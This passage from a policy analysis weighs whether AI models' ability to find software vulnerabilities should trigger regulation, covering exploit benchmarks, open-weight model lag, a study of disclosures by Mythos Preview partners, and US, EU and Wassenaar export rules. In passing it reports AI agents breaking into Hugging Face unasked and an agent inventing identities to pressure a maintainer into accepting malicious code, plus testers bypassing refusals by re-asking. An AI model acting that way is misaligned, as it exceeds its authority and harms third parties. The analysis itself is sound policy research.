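AISLE's record of finding new flaws supports its argument better than its tests on known ones. Its commercial system has been finding zero-days since mid-2025, before Mythos Preview existed. By April 2026, Fort had counted more than 180 CVEs in over 30 projects, including five in cURL and 15 in OpenSSL, an encryption library that much of the internet relies on. AISLE found all 12 of the vulnerabilities fixed in one OpenSSL release.

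FreeBSD offers the closest thing to a direct comparison, since Anthropic had chosen it as a showcase. Fort's *AISLE matches Anthropic Mythos on FreeBSD zero-days* reports that FreeBSD published eight security advisories in April 2026, of which three credited Anthropic and three credited his company, AISLE. His later essay, *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, claims that AISLE, using widely available models, matches Mythos at discovering zero-days and sometimes beats it.

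Maintainers confirmed these flaws, so the evidence that they are real does not rest on AISLE's word alone. But counting them is a poor way to compare models. The FreeBSD count, three for each company, ignores severity and covers one month in which the companies may have spent quite different amounts of money and staff time. Fort also says that AISLE outranks Anthropic in four of the eight categories in a tracker at the University of California, Berkeley.

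The record is also weak evidence about the small models in Fort's April test, because AISLE's full system and its researchers produced it. AISLE uses a range of models and picks the best one for each task. Its scaffold is private, so an attacker can't download the system that produced those 180 CVEs. A novice couldn't build something similar, but a well-funded group probably could, which weakens the case for restricting a single model.

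### Calculating the capability gain

These disputes are hard to settle partly because testers gave the models different amounts of help. A regulator who wants a threshold relative to public models needs to define capability gain more strictly, as what a model finds beyond the best public model when both have the same budget and help. For example, Anthropic's comparison suggests that Fable 5's gain was zero on the flaws in Amazon's report.

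Suppose a regulator tests models under identical conditions on 100 software flaws that none of them has seen. A new model finds 60, the best public model finds 52 and the best open-weight model finds 40. The new model finds 8 more than the best public model and 20 more than the best open-weight one.

Either baseline can be reasonable. If the regulator restricts only the new model, attackers can switch to the best public one, so 8 is the relevant figure and quoting 20 would overstate the benefit. If the regulator could restrict every hosted model of similar ability, attackers would have to use open-weight models, and 20 would be a better guide to what the restrictions achieve.

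The gain over public models also shrinks when those models improve, even if the new model stays the same. If a public model released six months later finds 58 of the flaws, the gain falls from 8 to 2. A regulator would need to repeat the comparison whenever a strong public model appeared.

Subtracting the best public model's total from the new model's can understate what the new model adds. Suppose the new model finds 60 flaws and the public model finds 52, including 45 that both find. The totals differ by 8, but an attacker who already uses the public model would gain the 15 flaws that only the new model finds.

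A hundred flaws would also be too few to measure a gain of eight flaws. With that much overlap, the margin of error is about nine flaws either way, so the two models might be equally good. Using 400 flaws would halve the margin as a share of the total, but DARPA's large competition had only 63 planted flaws.

An "equal budget" can mean equal money or equal computing. If a new model has a 30% chance of finding a flaw in one run, and a cheap model has a 1% chance but costs a hundredth as much, the cheap model gets 100 runs for the price of one. If those runs are independent, its chance of finding the flaw at least once is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%, about twice the new model's chance. But it would also produce 100 runs' worth of false alarms, and extra runs would not help if the flaw were entirely beyond its ability. The disagreement over Fort's argument for many cheap models is about whether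 more runs can make up for a weaker model, and the answer may differ from flaw to flaw.

Mythos found fewer flaws than three other models in one test, so its capability gain over them was negative on that measure. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (2026) tested models on a kind of web flaw that lets users open other people's records, for instance by changing a number in a web address. In August, Mythos found 13.9% of the known flaws. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, found 16.0%, Kimi K3 found up to 24.4%, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%.

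But Semgrep could run Mythos only inside Anthropic's code-scanning product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and it judged Mythos's answers by a different method. The percentages may also have different denominators. Semgrep gives a total of 144 real flaws, so GLM-5.2's 16.0% would be 23 flaws. But GLM-5.2 cost $4.29 per run and $0.23 per real flaw found, which implies about 19, one fewer than Mythos found. In the same study, changing the scaffold around GPT-5.6 Sol changed the share of flaws it found by a factor of 6.5, so a regulator who compared two models in different scaffolds would mostly be measuring the difference between the scaffolds.

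### How far open-weight models trail

In July 2026, AISI published its first public estimate of how far the best open-weight models were behind the best closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the lag at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. The lag was 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

AISI measured each open-weight model's lag by finding the earlier closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. On simulated attacks on whole networks, it performed only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. In the main network simulation, it did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and was not among the leading models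 even then, so its lag there was longer than the headline range suggests.

These tasks also cover exploitation, cryptography and other skills, so the lag on discovery alone could be shorter or longer. AISI says it probably underestimated the open-weight models slightly, because it did not tune its setup to them. It also warns that its estimate does not predict when open-weight models will match the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

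Kimi K3, whose developer planned to release its weights in late July, was a partial test of that. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well behind the leading models. In one of ten attempts, it completed a simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first model to complete, in April. By that measure, an open-weight developer was only about three months behind. But when the testers asked it to exploit 41 known browser flaws, it never ran its own code on the target, while the best models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. A government worried about reliable exploits would have concluded that the lead was still large.

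Later estimates do not show the gap closing steadily. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on a combined index of hacking ability, 6 to 7 months behind the best closed models. GLM-5.3 was available by late August, so its level matches that of the best closed models from about February or earlier, before Mythos Preview.

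In November the testing company Vals reported a smaller difference in ability, but did not express it in months. According to Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top*, a Romanian report on a *WIRED* story, a DeepSeek model achieved 73% of the goals in two simulated networks, while OpenAI's restricted GPT-6 Sol Daybreak achieved 81%. In the harder network, DeepSeek's model achieved 21 of the 31 goals and OpenAI's achieved 27. Each attempt cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek's model and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's, so an attacker could make at least five DeepSeek attempts for the price of one with OpenAI's model. However, two networks are a small sample, and the test measured the ability to break into networks, not to find flaws in source code.

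The closed models kept improving too. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 1 December 2026) reports that both models broke into AISI's best-defended simulated network in every completed run. GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time. An open-weight model that reached Mythos Preview's level that month would still have been well behind the best closed models, but would have given everyone the abilities that Anthropic restricted in April.

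### How much time a restriction buys

If open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, restricting a closed model keeps its abilities from people who rely on open-weight models for about that long. After that, they can download a model with similar abilities, and the restriction mainly affects law-abiding customers. AISI calls that lag "preparation time" for defenders.

Defenders can't spend the whole lag between a frontier model and a comparable open-weight model searching for flaws, because fixing them also takes time. Maintainers may use the full 90 days that finders commonly allow for a fix, and large organisations then take another 30 to 60 days to install it. A flaw can therefore stay open for four to five months after it is found. With a seven-month lag, defenders have two to three months to find flaws that they can fix before attackers catch up. With a four-month lag, even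 a flaw found on the first day may still be open on some machines when the open-weight model arrives.

Restricting a model delays attackers less if another company already offers a comparable hosted model. GPT-5.5 appeared in the same month as Mythos Preview, so restricting Mythos Preview alone may have delayed some kinds of hacking by weeks instead of months. Developers can tighten the safeguards on hosted models, but the open-weight models that AISI tested had little protection against misuse. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and AISI got past this by asking again.

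The restriction could lengthen the lag if open-weight developers improve their models partly by training on the answers of the leading ones, as the White House reportedly feared in the case of Mythos. It wouldn't slow developers who make the same advances independently. The lag is an average from past models, so a government can't know in advance whether open-weight models will catch up with a particular restricted model in three months or ten. It could set a date for reviewing the restriction, perhaps after three months, and test the newest open-weight models on the same secret flaws before deciding whether to extend it.

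## Whether more discovery leads to attacks or to repairs

Delaying attackers by a few months is worthwhile only if they would have spent that time turning new flaws into attacks, or if defenders use it to make repairs. In laboratory tests in 2026, some models became able to exploit flaws soon after becoming good at finding them. Outside the laboratory, defenders with access to Mythos Preview disclosed far more flaws, and researchers could not detect a rise in attacks. That evidence covers only about six months, when most attackers presumably had weaker models.

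### From a flaw to a working exploit

In May 2026, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic published results from ExploitBench, a test that Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. A model gets a vulnerable copy of V8 and the repair, so it does not have to find the flaw. It has 300 turns to build an exploit. A program checks the result for 16 abilities, from triggering the flaw to running the attacker's code.

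Every model could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview used 21 of the 41 to run its own code. No other model did this in the standard set-up, though one did it with two flaws inside a private scaffold.

ExploitGym is broader, with 898 repaired flaws from open-source programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The model starts with a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to gain access it should not have. In the main version, the testers switch off the target's extra defences. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Mosk reports 120 for GPT-5.5. Mythos Preview broke in on another 69 tasks through a flaw other than the one it was given, so it sometimes found and exploited a flaw in the same attempt.

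A third test, SCONE-bench, requires both skills. The model must find a flaw in a smart contract, a program that holds cryptocurrency, and steal the money in a simulation. In the updated test, Mythos Preview stole from all 12 contracts and took $35 million in total, about 75% more than the next model. Much of that lead came from contracts, since no other model succeeded on all of them, and with only 12 in the test, one that holds a lot of money can change the totals considerably.

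Anthropic ran its own models in these tests, although ExploitBench's developers checked the ExploitBench results. Mosk also cites ExploitBench scores from OpenAI and from the US government's testers at CAISI. Mythos Preview again scored highest, with 57.2 points, compared with 40.7 for GPT-5.5, 38.1 for Opus 4.8 and 21.4 for the open-weight GLM-5.2.

A larger doubt is that models may remember published exploits for old flaws. Astra's predecessor scored 78.5% on ExploitBench, according to Alex Goryachev. Astra scored 100%, but 39% on the version that OpenAI rebuilt from newer flaws, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The newer flaws may be harder, but if memory explains much of the drop, the older test overstates how well models exploit flaws that nobody has written about.

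### Exploits that start from a repair

An attacker who works back from a published repair does not need to discover anything. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) tested how well Anthropic's models could do this with their safeguards switched off, using 18 security repairs to Firefox's JavaScript engine. Each model got the changed lines of code, a severity rating and copies of the engine from before and after the repair. It had three attempts per flaw and no internet access.

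Each model first had to write an input that crashed the old version but not the new one. Mythos Preview did this for 14 of the 18 flaws and Opus 4.8 for 11. The researchers then asked the models to turn the crashes into working exploits. Mythos Preview produced eight, Opus 4.8 two, and Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 one each. Mythos Preview finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours.

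With only 18 flaws, luck could explain some of the gap between eight exploits and two. The results for Windows are more convincing. Xiao and colleagues took 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, that Microsoft had repaired in January and February 2026, after every model's training data ended. Microsoft does not publish the source code, so the models worked from the compiled program. Mythos Preview crashed the system through 18 of the 21 flaws and Opus 4.8 through 15. Mythos Preview used eight of them to take full control of the machine, which no other model did with any flaw. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in model usage, or about $2,000 each.

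Microsoft's predictions were a poor guide to what Mythos Preview could do. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited, and the model triggered 13 of those.

Turning these exploits into attacks would still take more work. The Firefox test used the JavaScript engine without the rest of the browser. The Windows exploits work only if the attacker already has an ordinary account on the machine. A real attacker would also have to choose targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

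But writing the exploit used to take long enough to give users time to update. In 16 of the 25 such cases that the security firm Mandiant examined in 2020, attackers needed a month or more. Firefox repairs appeared in the public code a median of 19 days before the release that contained them. Xiao and colleagues describe Windows Autopatch, Microsoft's automatic update service, as one of the faster systems. It takes about a week to offer a repair to 90% of enrolled machines and 11 days to force a restart. Mythos Preview needed less time than that for all eight Windows exploits.

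A limit on discovery would do little to stop attacks that start from a published repair, because the repair shows the attacker where to look. When defenders find more flaws, they also publish more repairs that attackers can work from. Whether attackers take advantage of them depends partly on how well a model can carry out the steps of an attack that come after finding the flaw.

### Attacking a whole network

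AISI tests whether models can carry out a complete attack on a simulated company network called The Last Ones. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The attack takes 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while Opus 4.6 averaged 16 and never finished. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts in its first evaluation, and AISI's May account reports three of ten. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed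 six of ten. It had also become the first model to get through Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in three of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to conclude with confidence that a model with six successes is better than one with three.

The test networks were easy targets because AISI started each model inside the network, had nobody defending it and imposed no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once inside, but that the test could not show whether it could attack well-defended ones.

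Later models did better against some defences but not others. Astra broke into AISI's best-defended simulated network in every completed run in December. Irregular had earlier reported that Astra consistently found and exploited serious flaws but could not break into fully hardened targets. The two organisations used different targets, so both results can be right. Astra had become much better at breaking in but not noticeably better at staying hidden. In Irregular's tests of evading detection, it scored 52%, against 51% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

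### Do models rank alike at every stage?

CyberGym gives models a description of each flaw, so it measures discovery only roughly, but it allows a comparison with later stages.

| Model | CyberGym: flaws reproduced | ExploitGym: flaws exploited, of 898 | The Last Ones: complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 66.6% (later revised to 74%) | 15 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.8% | 120 | 3 of 10 |
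| Claude Mythos Preview | 83.1% | 157 | 6 of 10 (newer version) |

The models rank in the same order in each column, but the gaps between them are very different. Mythos Preview reproduced at most a quarter more flaws than Opus 4.6 but exploited ten times as many. A regulator who saw only the first column would know which model was more dangerous but would badly underestimate the difference.

Models also do not always rank in the same order on different tests. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, 71.4% to 68.6%, though The Decoder notes that the gap is within the margin of error. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short tasks but not on whole networks. Kimi K3 once completed The Last Ones, a network attack test that Opus 4.6 never completed, but it never exploited a browser flaw to run its own code. A network attack may depend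 more on stolen passwords and careful planning than on difficult exploits, so the network and browser tests measure different skills.

A high discovery score also does not show how soon the ability to exploit flaws will follow. Opus 4.6, released on 5 February, could barely exploit anything, while Mythos Preview, announced about two months later on 7 April, could do so routinely. But Opus 4.8, released on 28 May, reproduced 78.1% of CyberGym's flaws and still produced only two exploits in the Firefox study and none in Windows. A regulator who had concluded from Mythos Preview that models good at discovery are also good at exploitation would have been wrong about Opus 4.8.

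A low score may be more informative than a high one. In these tests, no model that was poor at triggering flaws was good at exploiting them, which makes sense because an exploit has to trigger the flaw first. But a model could be bad at searching a large program and good at exploiting flaws that someone else found.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

On 11 May 2026, Google's threat researchers reported the first confirmed case of criminals using AI to develop a working zero-day exploit. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) describes a flaw in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. The exploit bypassed two-factor authentication, the check that many systems make after a user enters a password. The criminals planned to use it on a large scale, but their mistakes in implementing it probably hindered them. Google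 told the tool's developers, who released a fix.

*Google Disrupts First AI-Developed Zero-Day Exploit Campaign* (Expert Insights, 2026) reports that AI helped the group behind the campaign find and exploit a zero-day flaw. Google did not identify the model, but did not believe it was its own Gemini.

This case is good evidence that AI-assisted discovery can lead to an attempted attack. The group probably did not have Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was giving only to selected organisations, so restricting that model would not have stopped the attempt. The group's mistakes also show how an attack can go wrong after the discovery. But one case cannot show how common such attacks are. Investigators usually cannot tell from an exploit how its author found the flaw, so other cases could easily have gone unrecognised.

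Some later incidents involved AI agents in tests rather than criminals. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, though nobody had asked them to attack the company. An agent in AISI's tests invented online identities to pressure the maintainer of a real project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. These incidents show that models can act against real targets, but not that criminals are using newly discovered flaws.

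It is also unclear how much the newest models help novices. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by AISI, in which 157 people, half of them with AI tools, attempted hacking tasks that included finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. A trial like this is the best way to separate the model's contribution from the user's, but this one ended in January 2026, before Anthropic released Opus 4.6 or any later model.

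### What happened when defenders got Mythos Preview

Project Glasswing provides better evidence on repair, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to some companies and not others. Mosk, of Queen Mary University of London, compared the flaws that both groups disclosed before and after it did so. His data include all 176,384 CVEs published between January 2024 and October 2026, plus 720 flaws listed only in China's national database. He assigned each flaw to the company whose product it affected.

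Thirteen large US firms had access, including Microsoft, Google and Apple. Mosk mainly compared them with 267 Chinese firms, because Anthropic had barred Chinese-owned companies from using any of its models. He also compared them with 26 large non-Chinese firms, such as Adobe and Intel. That second comparison stops in May 2026, because in June Anthropic gave access to about 150 more organisations without naming them.

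Comparing the 13 firms only with their own past would mix up the effect of Mythos Preview with anything else that changed in 2026. Comparing them only with Chinese firms in the same month would mix it up with differences in size. Mosk's method, called difference-in-differences, compares how much each group changed:

log(1 + *N*) = firm effect + month effect + β × access

*N* is the number of flaws in a firm's products that became public that month. The firm effect accounts for each firm's usual level, and the month effect accounts for changes across all firms. Access is 1 for a firm that has Mythos Preview and 0 otherwise, so β measures the extra change at firms with access. Mosk estimates β at 0.784. Since e<sup>0.784</sup> is about 2.2, disclosures at firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms.

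The method works only if the two groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. There is no clear sign that they were already diverging in the months before access, and when Mosk pretended that the launch had happened a year earlier, he found no effect. He also found no sign that Chinese firms had started hiding more flaws, though public data would not show flaws that the authorities kept entirely secret.

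The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Against the 26 non-Chinese firms, β is 0.339, an increase of about 40%, but that comparison includes only the first two months after the launch. Another of Mosk's checks allows for a separate change in February, when Anthropic released Opus 4.6 to the public. The increase associated with Mythos Preview then drops to about 63%, and a further 57% dates from the release of Opus 4.6. Some of that 57% is probably due to Mythos Preview, because the partners were already using it in March, but Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, may still have produced a good part of the increase.

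Flaws that require understanding what the software is supposed to do, such as a missing permission check, rose about as much as those AI finds most easily, which a crash or another automatic test can confirm. The firms were also finding new flaws, not just publishing old reports. The median time between reserving a CVE number and publishing the flaw fell from 75 days to 22, and the number of flaws found by the average firm's own staff rose from about four a month to 32.

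#### The effect on independent researchers

Independent researchers, who often earn bug bounties, did not get access to Mythos Preview and had to compete with it. Mosk followed 7,237 of them who were credited with finding a flaw in 2024. Those who had worked only on the 13 firms' software reported 57% fewer flaws in it, relative to researchers who had not worked on it, and about two and a half times as many in other companies' software. They were as likely as before to report a flaw in a given month.

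If researchers moved away from the 13 firms' code because of Mythos Preview, companies without access gained some of the benefit. But the effect is small, at about one fewer flaw in that code every two years for each researcher who had worked mostly on it. Mosk also found signs that these researchers had started to move away during 2025, before the model existed. Meanwhile, outside reports to the 13 firms roughly tripled, mainly because of researchers who had received no credit in 2024.

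#### Whether attackers used the flaws

The share of the 13 firms' flaws that attackers exploited within a month of publication fell by about two thirds relative to the Chinese firms, but the number of exploited flaws did not change measurably. If attackers use six of 300 published flaws one year and six of 600 the next, the share halves from 2% to 1% although there are just as many attacks. Mosk thinks a similar rise in published flaws explains his result, and calls the fall "suggestive rather than established".

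About 6.5 flaws a month were exploited within three months of publication both before and after the launch, even though the 13 firms published many more flaws after it. Public exploit code, which researchers often write as a demonstration, increased roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers therefore had more flaws and more ready-made code to choose from but apparently did not use them more often, which fits the view that they are short of time or staff rather than flaws.

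Exploitation is so rare that Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. He also cannot tell whether defenders found flaws that attackers would otherwise have used. If they did, the number of zero-day attacks should eventually fall. It had not fallen yet, but before the launch, attackers had probably already developed many of the zero-days they used in that period.

### Where repair falls behind

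The firms in Mosk's study did not take detectably longer to repair flaws. He used reports from the Zero Day Initiative, a bug bounty programme that records when it tells a company about a flaw and when the company releases a fix. His estimates rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. The groups that maintain versions of Linux also kept up, with a median delay of one day after publication.

But repair was slow even before the launch, when the 13 firms fixed only 28% of the flaws in this sample within 90 days. The data also leave out flaws that a company has found but not yet fixed or disclosed, so they would not show a backlog. In May, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 severe flaws, most not yet disclosed.

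The largest companies may be working through this backlog reasonably quickly. Mosk's estimate of roughly 470 extra disclosures a month makes the backlog look enormous, but his method gives a small vendor as much weight as Microsoft. His firm-by-firm figures add up to about 1,900 disclosures a month from June to September, up from about 340 before April. With that increase, the 13 firms would need a little over six months to publish 10,000 extra flaws, although the 10,000 came from about 50 partners and included only severe flaws.

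Open-source maintainers are further behind. By late May they had fixed 14% of the severe flaws Anthropic had reported, and by 2 November they had fixed 12% of the reported flaws of all severities. Their total repairs had grown about eightfold since late May, but Anthropic's total reports had grown slightly faster. Many of these maintainers are volunteers or small teams, while the firms in Mosk's study can assign hundreds of engineers to repairs.

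A smaller organisation can keep up if it searches its own code and has staff ready to fix what it finds. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a month of weekly hackathons in which staff from nine UK government organisations used leading models to search their public code. They identified 407 weaknesses for £13,000 in model usage, or about £32 each, not counting staff time. Some were already known and under control. The teams fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

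One of the critical flaws was in the code repository of an important digital service. It let an outsider run commands on the machine that automatically processed code changes, and possibly steal its passwords. Anyone could read the code, so an attacker could have searched for the flaw in the same way.

The Centre found that how teams used the models mattered more than which model they chose. The models produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them. The teams with the best results gave each model a narrow task, challenged its findings in later stages, and kept an expert involved. The Centre concluded that "Finding isn’t the same as fixing", since staff still had to put each repair through the normal process. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar two-week exercise on the institute's own cloud systems, in which staff found and fixed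 several real faults. Neither exercise included a comparison group, and both organisations owned the systems they tested, so they could start repairs without persuading anyone else.

### Who gains, and for how long

The discovery of vulnerabilities has so far predicted maintainers' workload better than it has predicted attacks. Within weeks of getting Mythos Preview, large firms were disclosing more flaws, while the number that attackers exploited stayed about the same. But this evidence comes from defenders using the model, so it cannot show that discovery would be equally harmless if attackers had it too.

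If open-weight models are four to seven months behind, attackers could expect one at the level of the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and GLM-5.3 had apparently not reached that level by late August. Mosk's analysis of exploitation within three months covers flaws published by June at the latest, so most attackers in his data probably had weaker models than that. The benefits he found may shrink once attackers have better models.

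Whether more discovery leads to attacks or to repairs will probably depend more on how fast people install repairs than on how many flaws remain to be found. Companies that find flaws in their own products and update them automatically could gain an advantage even over attackers with equally good models. Mozilla has already moved Firefox's minor updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. Highly skilled attackers would gain most from finding new flaws because they can already carry out the later stages of an attack. Less skilled attackers may gain more from models that turn published repairs into exploits.

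People who cannot update quickly are the most exposed. Xiao and colleagues point to industrial control systems and medical devices, which often depend on the manufacturer for updates or can be taken out of service only at fixed times. A hospital may have to wait months to install a repair on a scanner, while a model like Mythos Preview could give an attacker a working exploit the day the repair comes out.

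## Whether a workable rule can be written

No published law or government order restricts an AI model because it can find vulnerabilities. Existing rules apply to models that took a lot of computing to train, that exceed a secret threshold, or that an official considers too risky to export. Governments once tried to write a hacking ability directly into law, in a 2013 export agreement, and spent the next four years correcting the wording.

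### What triggers the existing rules

Ten days before the controls on Fable 5, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that set up a voluntary federal review of AI models. The review covers any model whose "advanced cyber capabilities" exceed a classified threshold. The director of the NSA decides which models exceed it, after consulting other officials. Participating developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to other trusted partners, and help the government choose those partners. That part of the order does not authorise mandatory licences for releasing models.

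Finding vulnerabilities may well count towards the classified threshold, but the published order does not mention it in connection with the threshold. It mentions vulnerabilities only in the section on defence, which sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for them and the distribution of repairs, and tells officials to look for grant money for AI tools that detect them.

The agencies finished the framework by their deadline in early August. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to The Next Web, but the tests and the threshold stayed classified. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House had no plans to publish any of the framework. It was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

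It is debatable how voluntary the review is. *License to model* (2026), by the law firm HSF Kramer, says that Anthropic showed the government its new model before release and worked with officials to reduce the risks, but the government still imposed export controls. S&P Global reports that in July, Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the process in the order. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the June controls as the preclearance regime that the order had disclaimed. That is a slight overstatement, since the controls applied to only one company and two models, but other developers would be unwise to ignore the example.

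In September, six companies also signed a voluntary, one-page White House accord. Its terms include internal controls to stop models from hacking into other systems, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies later agreed to hire external auditors by the end of December.

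#### Export law

The June controls rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a single company, by confidential letter, that it needs a licence for a particular export. The Harvard Law Review essay *Is Access to Fable an Export?* reports that Lutnick cited two authorities in his letter. One was a power to place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other was a regulation on military intelligence users in certain countries, although the order applied to foreign nationals from all countries. Lutnick did not explain in the letter which military intelligence uses the models would serve. Kessler told Congress that no interagency review had taken place and that the law did not require one.

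It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology itself is released. Fable 5's users get answers but never see the model's parameters, and the Commerce Department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a user who collects enough answers can train another model to copy some of the original's abilities. The Harvard essay argues that this is unconvincing because the rules do not treat a compiled program as released technology, even though a patient expert can work back from it to the source code.

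Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, is more sympathetic to the government. He considers its legal authority plausible, partly because the export rules define "technology" as information needed to develop or use controlled items, and a model's instructions for an attack might qualify. But he agrees that it is doubtful whether the rules cover remote use. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

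A discovery threshold based on export law would therefore have an uncertain legal basis. If the courts accept only the narrow reading, the government could stop Anthropic from sending a model's parameters abroad or showing them to foreign employees, but could not stop a customer in another country from using the model to search for flaws.

#### Europe and the American states

The EU's AI Act comes closest to naming discovery as a danger, because its *Recital 110* lists "vulnerability discovery" among the ways a model could enable cyberattacks. A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duty of its own. The relevant duties apply to models that pose systemic risk, which the Act presumes from the amount of computing used in training.

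Developers of those models can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Companies that sign must assess four named risks, including cyber offence, and the code lists automated vulnerability discovery as one way a model could make attacks worse. They must then decide whether each risk is acceptable and reduce it if it is not. In Europe, a model comes under the rules because of its training, and its ability to find flaws affects only what the developer must do next.

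California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also set a training compute threshold, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. California requires large developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. That risk concerns the last stage of an attack, and neither law mentions finding vulnerabilities. A draft bill in Congress would temporarily override some state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

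### The 2013 control on intrusion software

The members of the Wassenaar Arrangement wanted to stop companies from selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software as software designed to avoid detection or defeat a computer's protections. To meet the definition, the software must also either take or alter data, or change the normal path of a program so that it runs instructions from outside. A working exploit for the surname program would fit, because it gets past the machine's defences and makes the program run the attacker's instructions.

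Because the negotiators knew that researchers exchange exploits, they controlled the tools for creating, delivering and operating intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. In export law, technology includes know-how, so a researcher could need a licence to explain to a maintainer in another country how to exploit a flaw. A multinational company could need one if its staff discussed an attack on their own network across a border. In her Luta Security post, Moussouris calls this effect inadvertent and says it threatened "catastrophic delays for defenders".

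The Commerce Department published a draft of the American version in May 2015. It proposed normally refusing licences for products with zero-day exploit capabilities, a trigger close to the kind people now suggest for AI models. Many security companies and researchers objected, and the United States went back to renegotiate the text.

In December 2017 the members exempted vulnerability disclosure and incident response from the control on technology. Both exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. A researcher may explain a flaw, and how to exploit it, to the people responsible for fixing it. The members also narrowed the control on tools from those that operate intrusion software to those that command and control it, and they excluded ordinary software updates. The United States did not adopt the revised controls until 2021.

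Moussouris concludes from this history that export controls on AI models would harm defence "while doing nothing to impede attackers". The 2017 revision supports only part of that conclusion. It shows that the first wording did harm, but also that negotiators could remove much of the harm once defenders joined the negotiations. It does not show whether the controls ever hindered the sale of spyware.

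An exemption by purpose would be harder to apply to AI. A researcher who writes to a maintainer knows who will read the message. An AI developer usually does not know who is asking its model to find flaws, so it would have to verify users' identities. The Wassenaar members also took four years to correct their text, while open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

### Problems that any draft has to solve

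#### Who tests, and how

Under the June order, the NSA director helps set the standard and then decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody outside the government can catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, act as outside assessors, with government agencies making the final decision. Because these centres depend for money on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, and not on developers, they would be more independent of Anthropic than of the officials whose work they were checking.

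The rule also has to specify the budget and the scaffold. A regulator could test the model with both a standard scaffold and the developer's best one, and count the higher score.

To discourage weak testing, a regulator could reopen the decision and fine the developer if an outsider with the same budget later got a much higher score from the same model. This would work for a hosted model, but with an open-weight model the correction would come after people had downloaded it.

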